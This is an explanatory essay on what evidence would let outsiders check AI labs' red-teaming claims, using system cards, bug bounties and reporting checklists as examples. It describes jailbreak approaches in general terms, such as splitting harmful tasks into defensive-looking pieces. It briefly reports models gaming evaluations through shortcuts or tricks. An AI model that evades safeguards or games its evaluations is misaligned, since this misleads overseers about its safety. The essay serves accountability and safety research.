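# What evidence would let outsiders check an AI lab's internal red-teaming claims

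## What a red-teaming claim says and why outsiders cannot check it

Red teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how someone could make it fail or cause harm. Companies that build large AI models ("labs"), such as Anthropic and OpenAI, red-team each new model before they release it. The attackers include the lab's own staff, hired outside testers and other AI models. The lab then reports the results itself, usually in a system card, the document it publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards.

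System cards are long. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on biological, chemical and cyber capabilities, AI self-improvement, safeguards and the company's internal use of the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 200 pages, about four of which cover attempts to break the cybersecurity safeguards.

Safeguards are measures meant to stop people misusing a model: training that makes it refuse, filters, monitoring, and controls on accounts. Many of the filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that scan a conversation and block the main model from answering when a request looks dangerous. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which get through only requests that were probably harmless, from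 narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour. Labs worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across many forbidden requests.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces red-teaming, the practice of playing the enemy, to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red for its opponent. The RAND Corporation used red for the Soviet Union in its Cold War simulations, and in the 1980s the US National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems. The aim was to find what the planners had missed. The paper criticizes AI companies for narrowing this practice to a search for flaws in models they have already built.

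*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how red teamers, who once looked for weak points, now also report attack success rates. An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as met within a stated number of attempts. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. People use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another, or that a repair worked. One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, and anyone with access to the same system can try it. To check a low or zero rate, an outsider would have to examine all the attacks that failed and judge how good they were.

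### One sentence taken apart

Suppose a system card includes the line "Our red team spent 2,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak." This line is invented, but Anthropic has made similar claims. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that an external bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws, had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Three days later, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* reported the same outcome from "thousands of hours" of combined testing by its own teams, private organisations and two governments.

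A red-teaming claim leaves out most of the facts needed to judge it: which system the team attacked; who was on the team; how many tries, how much time and what tools the team was allowed; what counted as success; how many attempts the team made and how many succeeded; what the lab omitted; and what the lab changed afterwards.

A lab has many versions of a model at any time. Anthropic takes snapshots during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards, and its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model behind different filters. Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests without the additional safeguards it applies in production. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, went further in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). It switched the cyber safeguards off and warned that the results do not describe the public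 product. Testing a model without safeguards is useful because it shows what the model can do. But it supports different claims from testing the full product, even if both take 2,000 hours, and readers can't tell from the phrase "our red team" which version was tested.

It also matters who was attacking, because an hour of testing by one team is evidently not equivalent to an hour by another. The bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 after 1,000 hours, while Anthropic reported that AISI had made progress towards one "within a brief initial testing window".

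Hours also don't convert neatly into attempts. Anthropic reports that one contractor, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and sent over 6,500 requests, or about 88 an hour. At that pace, 2,000 hours would yield about 176,000 requests, but a team that spent an hour designing each attack would make only 2,000. Some hours are not human labor at all. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports over 700,000 hours of processor time spent searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. The attacker's tools and the rules of the test also matter. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, the attacker is an AI model that can call the target 400 times, learns when the safeguards have blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to try another route. An attacker who loses his account after a few blocked requests has a much harder job.

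Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as one that can "very broadly bypass" the safeguards and unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities, but the definition doesn't specify how many capabilities make a wide range. The company's headline finding for Fable 5.1 used a different term, reporting no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Its example of one is a universal jailbreak that is easy to discover and easy to turn into a weapon, on a model that gives attackers a large advantage. A universal jailbreak that took great skill to find might not count as critical.

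Disputes about jailbreaks often come down to this criterion. Shortly after Fable 5's release, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had broken it. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports the company's reply that a true jailbreak must get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack, and that his examples contained only general information from public sources. A year earlier, according to SC Media, an OpenAI spokesperson said GPT-5 had undergone about 5,000 hours of red teaming, and at least three groups of researchers then claimed to have jailbroken the model. In both cases, everyone may have been telling the truth. Anthropic says the industry has no consensus on how to describe the severity of a jailbreak.

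A lab can also truthfully report "no universal jailbreak" whether its testers had no successes at all or hundreds of narrow ones. In the Trajectory Labs test, for example, the testers found no universal jailbreak but reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that one was permitted work (finding and patching a flaw) and that in the other ten the testers had split the task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a software flaw. The other four did, with a weaker model's help. Anthropic's reasons are specific enough to dispute, which is uncommon for such claims. But Anthropic made the final ruling on its own product, and its card describes the transcripts without printing them.

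Omissions are harder to discuss because readers see them only when a lab discloses them. Anthropic disclosed that it removed two tasks that had stopped working from its automated attacker test, added seven, and reran the test on four models. A lab could make the same changes without disclosing them, leave out a run that crashed, or never try a whole kind of attack. Majumdar and colleagues note that most testing processes use only English, so when a lab reports that nobody broke its model, testers may not have tried attacks in other languages, such as Hindi.

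Finally, labs repair what red teams find, so the system that users get may differ from the one the team attacked. SecureBio, an outside testing group, received several configurations of OpenAI's model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). In an early configuration with the separate classifiers switched off, the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a new variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards refused throughout. Red teaming is supposed to lead to such repairs, but hours spent attacking the early variant are weak evidence about the later one unless someone repeats the attacks.

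### Whether it happened, whether it is right, whether it is enough

Someone who doubts the 2,000-hour sentence may be doubting any of three things.

The most basic doubt is whether the test took place as described, with people really spending 2,000 hours attacking the system the lab names. Records are the evidence for this, especially the attack log, which holds the input, output, system version, time and verdict for each attempt.

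A test can take place as described and still give a wrong result. The judge may have marked real successes as failures. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that a judge is only a stand-in, often a very imperfect one, for the standard that people care about. The team may also have been too weak to break anything. A null result, in which no attack succeeds, looks the same whether the safeguards were strong or the attackers were poor. One remedy is a positive control, in which the team runs the same attacks on a model known to be breakable to show that the test can detect a failure.

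A correct result may not support the conclusion that someone draws from it. Chouldechova and colleagues compare red teaming to a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, compared with 40% on the old one. Those figures may be accurate for the patients in the trial, but whether the new drug is better also depends on whether those patients resemble other patients and whether three-year survival is the right measure, given side effects. They also imagine a test that counts an output as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus", which would reveal nothing about safety even if it were run flawlessly.

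Each of these doubts needs different evidence. Timesheets can show that the lab spent the 2,000 hours, but they don't support the claim that the model is safe to sell. An outsider who breaks the model in an afternoon weakens the safety claim without showing that the lab invented its hours.

The US government's clash with Anthropic in June 2026 was mostly about the last kind of doubt. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic accepted that the technique got past a safeguard, but found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. As far as anyone had shown, the claim of "no universal jailbreak" was still true, but the two sides disagreed about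 whether that was enough.

### Why the lab's word is hard to test

The lab runs or commissions the tests, keeps the logs, often rules on the doubtful cases and decides what to publish. Only the lab can see some of the relevant facts. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded to Pliny the Liberator by saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of his outputs and that a wider review of recent usage had found no real breach. Both statements may well be true, but outsiders have no usage records to check them against.

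Often the public gets less than that. OpenAI wrote that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. This statement gives a conclusion and names a method. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely reveals the precise conditions of a test, or whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. They argue that hiring outside testers only partly helps, because developers can still influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

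Labs also have a financial incentive to report good results, because a bad one can delay a launch. The June suspension, which took a new flagship model away from every customer for more than two weeks, gives some idea of what an adverse finding can cost. Even honest employees with a borderline transcript and a release date have a reason to prefer the reading that lets the release go ahead, and they can easily dismiss a crashed run that might have ended in a jailbreak as noise.

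Labs sometimes volunteer unfavorable results, which counts against a cynical view. Anthropic volunteered AISI's progress against Fable 5. OpenAI disclosed that it had adjusted the refusal boundaries of its GPT-6.2 models after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) credited the company for saying so plainly, though he was otherwise harsh about that system card. But readers cannot tell from such disclosures how much remains undisclosed. This also hurts careful labs, since a careless competitor can print the same sentence about 2,000 hours and readers cannot tell the two labs apart.

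### Four proposed remedies

Proposals for making such claims checkable fall into four broad positions.

- Labs should publish their methods and counts, including the failures, in enough detail for a reader to redo the reasoning.
- Labs should let outsiders attack the system themselves, because a result that others can reproduce does not rest on the lab's word.
- Third-party assessors, organisations outside the lab that test its systems or review its evidence, should examine the confidential material and publish their conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues propose; some of them might be embedded assessors, who work inside the lab with access to its internal systems.
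- Labs should limit what they release and who may see it, because a detailed record of attacks is also a manual for attackers.

Few people hold only one of these views, and labs already mix them. OpenAI, for example, has given AISI non-public prototypes of its safeguards and let AISI turn off some protections while looking for universal jailbreaks.

The choice between publication and confidential checking depends on several disputed points. If finding no failures in 2,000 hours of testing proves little even when the lab documents it perfectly, publishing the counts achieves less than its advocates hope. If a log can have gaps that nobody would notice, or describe a system other than the one on sale, an assessor who reads it in confidence may be no better able than the public to check the claim. A held-out challenge set, made up of test prompts kept from the lab so that it cannot train or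 tune against them, might avoid both problems, provided that the prompts do not leak and the lab cannot game them. Supporters of confidential checking also cite computer security, where customers accept attestations, which are signed statements by independent examiners that they have checked a described claim or control against a standard. It is disputed whether those statements have earned that trust.

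## The case for publishing methods and counts

Instead of the invented line about 2,000 hours, a lab could easily write: "From 3 to 28 August, twelve contractors attacked the release version of the model with all production filters on. They pursued 60 forbidden goals in 41,200 requests. Two outside biologists judged the results and counted three goals as met. We repaired two of the three weaknesses and repeated the attacks." This example is also invented, and readers would still have to take the lab's word for it. But a sceptic could ask about the third weakness, object that 60 goals are too few, or compare the figures with those for last year's model.

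Most people with a stake in a model will never get special access to test it or see the lab's confidential files. They include hospitals choosing a chatbot, reporters, legislators' aides and researchers in countries without an AI safety institute. All of them can read published counts, as can critics the lab would not have hired. For example, Mowshowitz posted a long commentary on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card four days after its publication. OpenAI had reported that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he read the similar scores as a sign of losing ground. That expectation is open to dispute, but neither he nor his critics need special access to debate it.

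Publishing the basic counts takes a lab little effort, because it already has them. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports some capability results as exact trial counts. According to the card, Mythos 5.1 wrote working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for its predecessor. It also produced full exploits in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a test built on flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. A company that counts these results can presumably also count how often its red team's attacks on the model succeed.

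Publishing methods and counts also commits the lab to statements that others could show to be false, unlike "we tested rigorously", which no evidence could contradict. For example, Anthropic stated that Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests, and Trajectory Labs could dispute that figure if it were wrong because it knows how many it sent.

When a lab publishes its reasoning, outsiders can also find the weak points in it. Anthropic played down the four Trajectory Labs exploits that needed a weaker model's help, partly because it expects such models to "produce comparable results when unaided". Its account of the sessions doesn't include a test of that expectation. If the expectation is wrong, Fable 5.1 did contribute something to the attacks. One of the four sessions targeted Log4Shell, a famous vulnerability from 2021, so an outside researcher could give a weaker model the same task and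 see how far it gets.

### What labs printed in autumn 2026

Anthropic's card, dated 1 September, describes several attacks on Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards. One used Anthropic's own automated attacker. Two contractors, Trajectory Labs and 10a Labs, ran others, and the security company Gray Swan ran its own automated attacker on two groups of tasks.

| Test | Attack budget | What counted as success | Result |
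|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated attacker | 400 calls per session, eight runs per model | A program confirms that the attacker reached a concrete goal | A chart of rates; "comparably robust" to Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | A working exploit; Anthropic reviewed the transcripts | None with Fable 5.1 alone; 11 candidate breaks |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts, manual and automated | Output that someone could weaponize; no criterion given | None |
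| Gray Swan, flawed code | 24 scenarios; attempts per scenario not given | A working exploit | None |
| Gray Swan, chat | 200 queries; attempts per query not given | "Useful" information; judge not named | 2 of 200 |

The automated attacker is the best documented of these. Its goals are things a program can verify, such as encrypting a victim's files and sending a signal to the attacker's server, so success doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of a transcript. Because Anthropic reran the revised test on older models, readers can attribute a difference between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 to the model rather than to changes in the test. Rerunning the test matters because new models replace old ones so quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November, ten weeks after the 5.1 card.

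Anthropic describes the attacker only as a "helpful-only" language model. Without the model's name, outsiders cannot repeat the test or judge how capable the attacker was. Anthropic also uses another AI model to catch runs in which the attacker satisfied the check by a trick, but does not report how often that model rejected an apparent success.

Gray Swan's chat result includes counts of both successes and queries. The two successes came from the 100 dual-use queries, which have legitimate uses as well as harmful ones, and none came from the 100 harmful queries. The card omits how many attempts the attacker had at each query. Two successes would be reassuring after a thousand tries per query and much less so after one. For 10a Labs, the card gives the number of prompts but not the number of goals, so 6,700 prompts might mean 6,700 goals tried once each or 67 goals tried a hundred times each.

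The card doesn't always make clear which version of the system Anthropic tested. Unless otherwise stated, the results come from the final snapshot of the model. But Fable 5.1's resistance to cyber misuse depends heavily on the classifiers around the model, and the pages on robustness give no version or date for those. The meaning of "Fable 5.1" also changes. In the cyber tests, it refers to the product with its filters. Two pages later, Anthropic uses it interchangeably with "Mythos 5.1" when describing tests of harmful requests run without those filters. Anthropic explains this at the top of the section, but a reader who quotes one later sentence could easily misreport what Anthropic tested.

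Anthropic gives the least detail about repairs. It writes that it tests to find and patch jailbreaks, but the robustness pages list none that it found in Fable 5.1 and then patched. It gave more detail about a repair in July, after the dispute with the US government. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a new classifier blocked the technique behind the export controls "in over 99% of cases". To weigh that figure, readers need to know how many cases there were and whether they were rewordings of one prompt or real variations on the technique.

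OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published the same week for its flagship model, has separate sections for static jailbreak tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, and multi-turn tests, which unfold over a conversation. OpenAI says it also replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and ran new rounds of automated attacks with its latest internal attackers. Knowing that it did both is helpful because replays can show that old fixes still work, but finding new vulnerabilities requires new attacks.

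The most specific figure is OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement if the two models faced the same requests. But without a count, 91.5% could mean 183 of 200 requests or 1,830 of 2,000. The figure also doesn't show what happened in the other 8.5%, where the model might have given dangerous help or a harmless partial answer. OpenAI presents the figure as a result of new training, but its safeguards also include separate classifiers, so the figure probably describes only one of the product's layers of protection.

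The best recent example of precision about versions comes from SecureBio, which is outside the labs. It lists the variants of GPT-6.2 Astra it received, all built on the same underlying model: one with the biological classifiers off, one with no biological safeguards at all, and others with full production safeguards. It got access on 26 October, reported preliminary findings on 30 October, received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the public release. A reader can work out from these dates that the testers had about a week with the updated versions. A lab could publish the same kind of timeline for its own red team.

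### What a complete report would contain

Several groups have drawn up lists of what a report should include. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, derived theirs from 25 earlier papers and then refined it through interviews with experts. An audit card covers six features of an evaluation:

- who the auditors are, including their expertise and background;
- what they evaluated and for what purpose;
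- how they did it, and how to interpret the scores;
- what access, computing power, time and money they had;
- how they were chosen and paid;
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected.

Throughout the card, the writer should justify their choices and state the assumptions and limitations. A lab can publish the card as a separate document or add the same information to a system card.

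OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists six things that outside evaluators should provide: the claim the evaluation is meant to support; the content of the tasks; the tested system, including its tools and safeguards; the budget in attempts, time and cost; the methods used to draw out the behaviour; and the checks for anything that might have distorted the result. All six apply equally well to a lab's own red team.

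The playbook's examples show how much a headline number can depend on these details. When AISI raised the budget in one cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. METR, an independent evaluator, measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had achieved some successes by exploiting shortcuts. When METR excluded those, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

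OpenAI's list would fill several of the gaps in the 2,000-hour sentence: the system, the attackers' budget and methods, and the claim at stake. It omits the number of successes, who the judge was, and the repairs that followed. Perhaps OpenAI assumed that a report would give its result, but labs often give theirs as a percentage or an adjective. The list also applies only "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some exemption is reasonable, because attack details can help attackers, but a lab that decides for itself what counts as a concern could withhold almost anything. Staufer and colleagues suggest redaction, which at least shows readers that something is missing.

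OpenAI's refusal figures are a good test of its list. They compare two models, and the playbook calls for comparisons to use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both models and to report all three. If OpenAI published these details with the two percentages, readers could judge whether the improvement was real.

Chemical and biological testing has its own standard, STREAM, from 2025. Labs that follow it explain, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how they graded the answers and how people performed on the same questions. The standard works better for question-and-answer tests of a model's knowledge than for open-ended attacks on its safeguards.

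The most demanding list is a 22-field template for null results in Kaur's *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026). Kaur asks for the exact number of trials, the exact number of harmful events and the unit of counting. If an expert sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one attempt. Other fields cover the statistical strength of the result, which depends on the number of independent trials.

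Kaur illustrates the problem of units with Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the number of bad responses could have been anywhere from 4 to 20. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response from the card, and that is the rate that matters to users, because they receive individual responses.

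A lab may not already have all the data needed to fill in the template, although Kaur says it would. It certainly has the trial and event counts, but one field is for how often the same attack procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, and another is for how often it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. Kaur writes that labs routinely build the unsafe kind of model but almost never report the resulting rate, and concedes that the rate for the safe kind is harder to estimate. A lab might reasonably begin with the counts and leave some of the other fields blank.

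### How far practice falls short

Kaur also made a preliminary review of nine disclosures from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, published between 2023 and May 2025. Across all nine, only one measured outcome had both an exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harmful behaviour. None of the disclosures included enough information to tell how independent the trials were of each other.

Staufer and colleagues found a similar pattern in 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025. They scored each feature from 0 (absent) to 2 (comprehensive), and the average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25) and on limitations (1.30), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and worst on how the evaluators were selected and paid (0.15). Scores varied even within one company, with averages for four Google DeepMind documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. These scores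 measure how fully a report describes the work, not how good the work was. A lab that said it had no outside review and explained why would get full marks for that item.

Both studies predate the cards of autumn 2026, which show signs of progress. Gray Swan's result, two successes in 200 queries, is an exact count of the kind that Kaur found only once in nine documents. Within a few pages of that count, however, Anthropic reports 10a Labs' result by quoting the testers' opinion that refusals were "consistently restrictive", without saying how many of the 6,700 prompts the model refused. A lab that can publish a count for one test can do so for another, so the uneven reporting looks more like the lack of a shared format than an unwillingness to disclose.

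### What the law requires

The law has begun to require some disclosure, but much of it concerns safety frameworks rather than red-teaming results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) examines these frameworks, in which companies set out in advance how they will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish one, and it must also cover models they use only internally. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but what would count as a violation remains unclear.

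In the European Union, developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice. The code requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework, which the regulator can examine but which is less useful to ordinary readers. Anthropic maintains a single compliance framework for both the Californian and European rules.

SB 53 also prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This strengthens the case for publishing exact numbers, because a false number is much easier to disprove than a false claim of "extensive testing". If a lab invented a count of failed attacks on its bioweapons safeguards, a prosecutor could compare the count with the logs.

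New York's legislature went further on record-keeping in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. Developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure, and keep those records for as long as the model was in use and five years afterwards. The governor signed the act that December, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the June text may not reflect what developers must now keep. It does show that lawmakers have considered and drafted a requirement to make tests replicable.

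Penalties for breaking a promise achieve little if the promise is vague. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate", and it is hard to show that a company has broken such a commitment. More precise promises are possible, since a company that matched the best of the twelve on each criterion would score 54%. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, so actual practice may be better or worse.

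The same researchers found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible revision from a retreat. System cards need change logs too, since a lab can edit a web page after critics have quoted it. OpenAI includes one in its GPT-6.2 card.

### The lab still writes the document

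An obvious objection is that the lab making the claim also supplies this evidence. A lab willing to exaggerate its hours could also exaggerate its counts, and readers couldn't tell from the table alone whether it was false. Staufer and colleagues themselves warn that even rigorous evaluations can mislead if the company reports them selectively.

Supporters of publication can answer that a lab is rarely alone in knowing the facts. Contractors know what they sent and what came back. Government testers and bounty hunters know their own results, and employees know which runs the company left out. If the lab makes a precise public statement, any of them can contradict it if it is wrong, provided that their contracts allow them to speak.

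If every lab filled in the same standard form, readers would also notice what was left out. At present, when a system card doesn't mention a judge, they can't tell whether the lab forgot to include it, thought it unimportant or preferred not to say. A false entry on the form would be a definite misstatement rather than just an unlucky choice of emphasis.

This doesn't help with a test that the lab ran but didn't report. For that, Kaur proposes pre-registration, in which the lab publishes its harm categories, sampling methods and decision criteria before it decides on deployment. Medical researchers adopted the practice for much the same reason. A lab that announced six tests and reported five would have to explain the missing one, though it could still run a seventh without disclosing it.

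Publishing methods and counts works best when readers doubt that a lab's conclusion follows from its test. A reader who learns that the attacker had 400 calls, or that the testers tried only English, can decide for themselves that the claim is too broad. Publishing works less well when readers doubt the lab's account of what happened in the test. Any reader can object that Anthropic's policy on split-up tasks is too lenient, but only someone who can read the Trajectory Labs transcripts can check whether they match Anthropic's description.

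## The case for letting outsiders attack the system themselves

Letting outsiders attack a model themselves requires less trust in the lab than any other way of checking its red-teaming claims. A researcher who breaks the model has her own transcripts, and she can give the prompt to a colleague who has never seen the lab's files. If the prompt works for him too, their finding doesn't depend on whether the lab counted its hours honestly or chose a lenient judge.

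Outside attacks also bring in people the lab did not choose. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* matched 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them. The labs ran 68% of the evaluations internally and helped fund some of the outside evaluators.

### One break against many failures

The claim that no jailbreak exists covers every possible input, so one jailbreak that others can reproduce refutes it. A failed attack shows only that one attacker, with a certain amount of skill and time, did not find one, and another attacker still may.

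Labs usually claim that a particular team found no jailbreak, and seldom that none exists. When it restored Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. The usual claim stays true even if an outsider finds a jailbreak a week later. But readers take it as a sign that the model is hard to break, and the outsider's success is evidence against that. The strength of that evidence depends on how much skill and time the break took. The lab's testers were probably looking in the wrong places if an amateur gets in within a day, but they may have done their job well if specialists need six months.

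Other people also have to be able to repeat the break, and the best-known claims against Fable 5 did poorly on this. *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, treated the model's restrictions as bypassed. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that Pliny the Liberator had only coaxed the model past its own refusals, which left the separate classifiers in place. When those classifiers block a request, the system passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Someone who misses the notice could mistake Opus's answer for Fable's. That might be why Anthropic said Fable 5 had not produced some of Pliny's outputs, though SecurityWeek doesn't report the company's reason.

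It was even harder for outsiders to check the Amazon report that led to the export controls. Katie Moussouris, a veteran of bug bounty programmes, wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read it. Anthropic had sent her a copy. By her account, Fable 5 refused to review flawed code for security problems but agreed to fix it, and the researchers then manually turned the results into scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work rather than a bypass. She may well be right, but the public had only the government's reaction, the company's rebuttal and the opinion of one reader the company had chosen. A reported attack that nobody else can examine is hard to trust for much the same reason as a lab's unsupported claim that it found nothing.

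### Anthropic's bounties as experiments

Bug bounties are the closest thing to a controlled test by outsiders. The two best-documented bounties tested Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, filters that the company trained on artificial examples of allowed and forbidden content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes both.

In the private test, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype wrapped around Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic gave them ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten. Nobody found one. However, the prototype also refused too many harmless questions and cost a lot to run, and Anthropic conceded that such a system might not be practical to deploy. The excessive refusals somewhat weaken the result,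 since a filter that blocked every question would also have prevented a universal jailbreak.

The public test ran for a week in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. On the third day it added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody cleared all eight for five days, and then four entrants did, one of them a pair working together. Anthropic ruled that one had used a universal jailbreak, another had used a borderline one, and the other two had used none that met its definition. It paid the four a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same totals, but this is only a modest outside check because HackerOne runs bounties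 for Anthropic.

If Anthropic had scheduled its public test for five days instead of seven, it could have truthfully reported that a large crowd had found no universal jailbreak. The private test ran much longer and found none. The two tests also differed in their questions and prizes, so we can't tell whether the public test found one because its crowd was better.

The break doesn't show that a criminal would have succeeded against the finished product. An automated grader told contestants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that repeatedly triggered them and fix the weaknesses it found.

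Anthropic was unusually open about its grader, a version of Claude. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% of those for the fourth question. Rerunning it would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of submissions. Anthropic also regraded the two people who had cleared seven questions but not the eighth.

The participant count is less clear. Anthropic reports 339 participants, and its chart shows 339 people passing the first question. Either everyone who tried the first question passed it, or the count leaves out those who didn't. If it leaves them out, more than 339 people tried, and the success rate was lower than the reported count implies.

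The programmer Willison (2025) was disappointed with the private test for a different reason. Anthropic had set a universal jailbreak as the goal, and he thought a method that worked on only some of the questions would still have exposed a worrying gap. Under the private test's rule, a contestant who got nine answers out of ten would not have changed the headline result. The public test's chart partly addresses this complaint, because it shows how many people passed each question.

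Anthropic published less detail about later rounds. In May 2025, it offered invited researchers up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased version of the classifiers (Anthropic, 2025). It closed the round later that month and moved the participants to a new one on Claude Opus 4, but the closing notice did not include their findings.

For the next generation of classifiers, Anthropic reported 1,700 hours of red teaming, 198,000 attempts, one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak. It also gave the vulnerability as a rate, 0.005 per thousand queries. The testers could have halved that rate by sending another 198,000 useless prompts, so the description of the vulnerability matters more than the rate.

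### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI has run similar contests since July 2025. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) asked researchers to find one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks, to answer ten questions on biological and chemical dangers. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) also used ten questions. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get them all answered with a single prompt in a fresh chat without triggering moderation, and $10,000 to the first team to get them all answered with several prompts. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) used five questions and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

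In July OpenAI (2026) made the contest a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the top prize to $50,000. It did not say how many people had entered the earlier rounds, how long they had spent or whether anyone had won. OpenAI might have raised the prize because nobody had won the $25,000, or because it wanted stronger attackers for a stronger model. Participants might know more, but they have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

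In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate scheme that anyone can apply to, the Safety Bug Bounty. It covers problems such as hijacked AI agents and leaks of proprietary information. It also sets a useful standard of proof for hijacking, which has to recur in at least half of attempts. But it excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI refers people who want to look for them to its private campaigns. Outsiders therefore can't use the public bounty to check OpenAI's claims about resistance to jailbreaks.

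### When an unclaimed prize counts as evidence

"Nobody won" could mean that the safeguards are strong. It could also mean that few people tried, that the prize was too small or that the rules made winning nearly impossible. To tell these apart, a reader needs to know:

- which model and safeguards the contestants faced, and whether the lab changed them during the contest;
- how the lab admitted people, how many made a serious attempt and how the hours were spread among them;
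- how many questions there were, what counted as an answer, and who or what judged it;
- the prize and the dates, including any changes along the way;
- how far the best contestants got;
- what the contestants are free to say afterwards.

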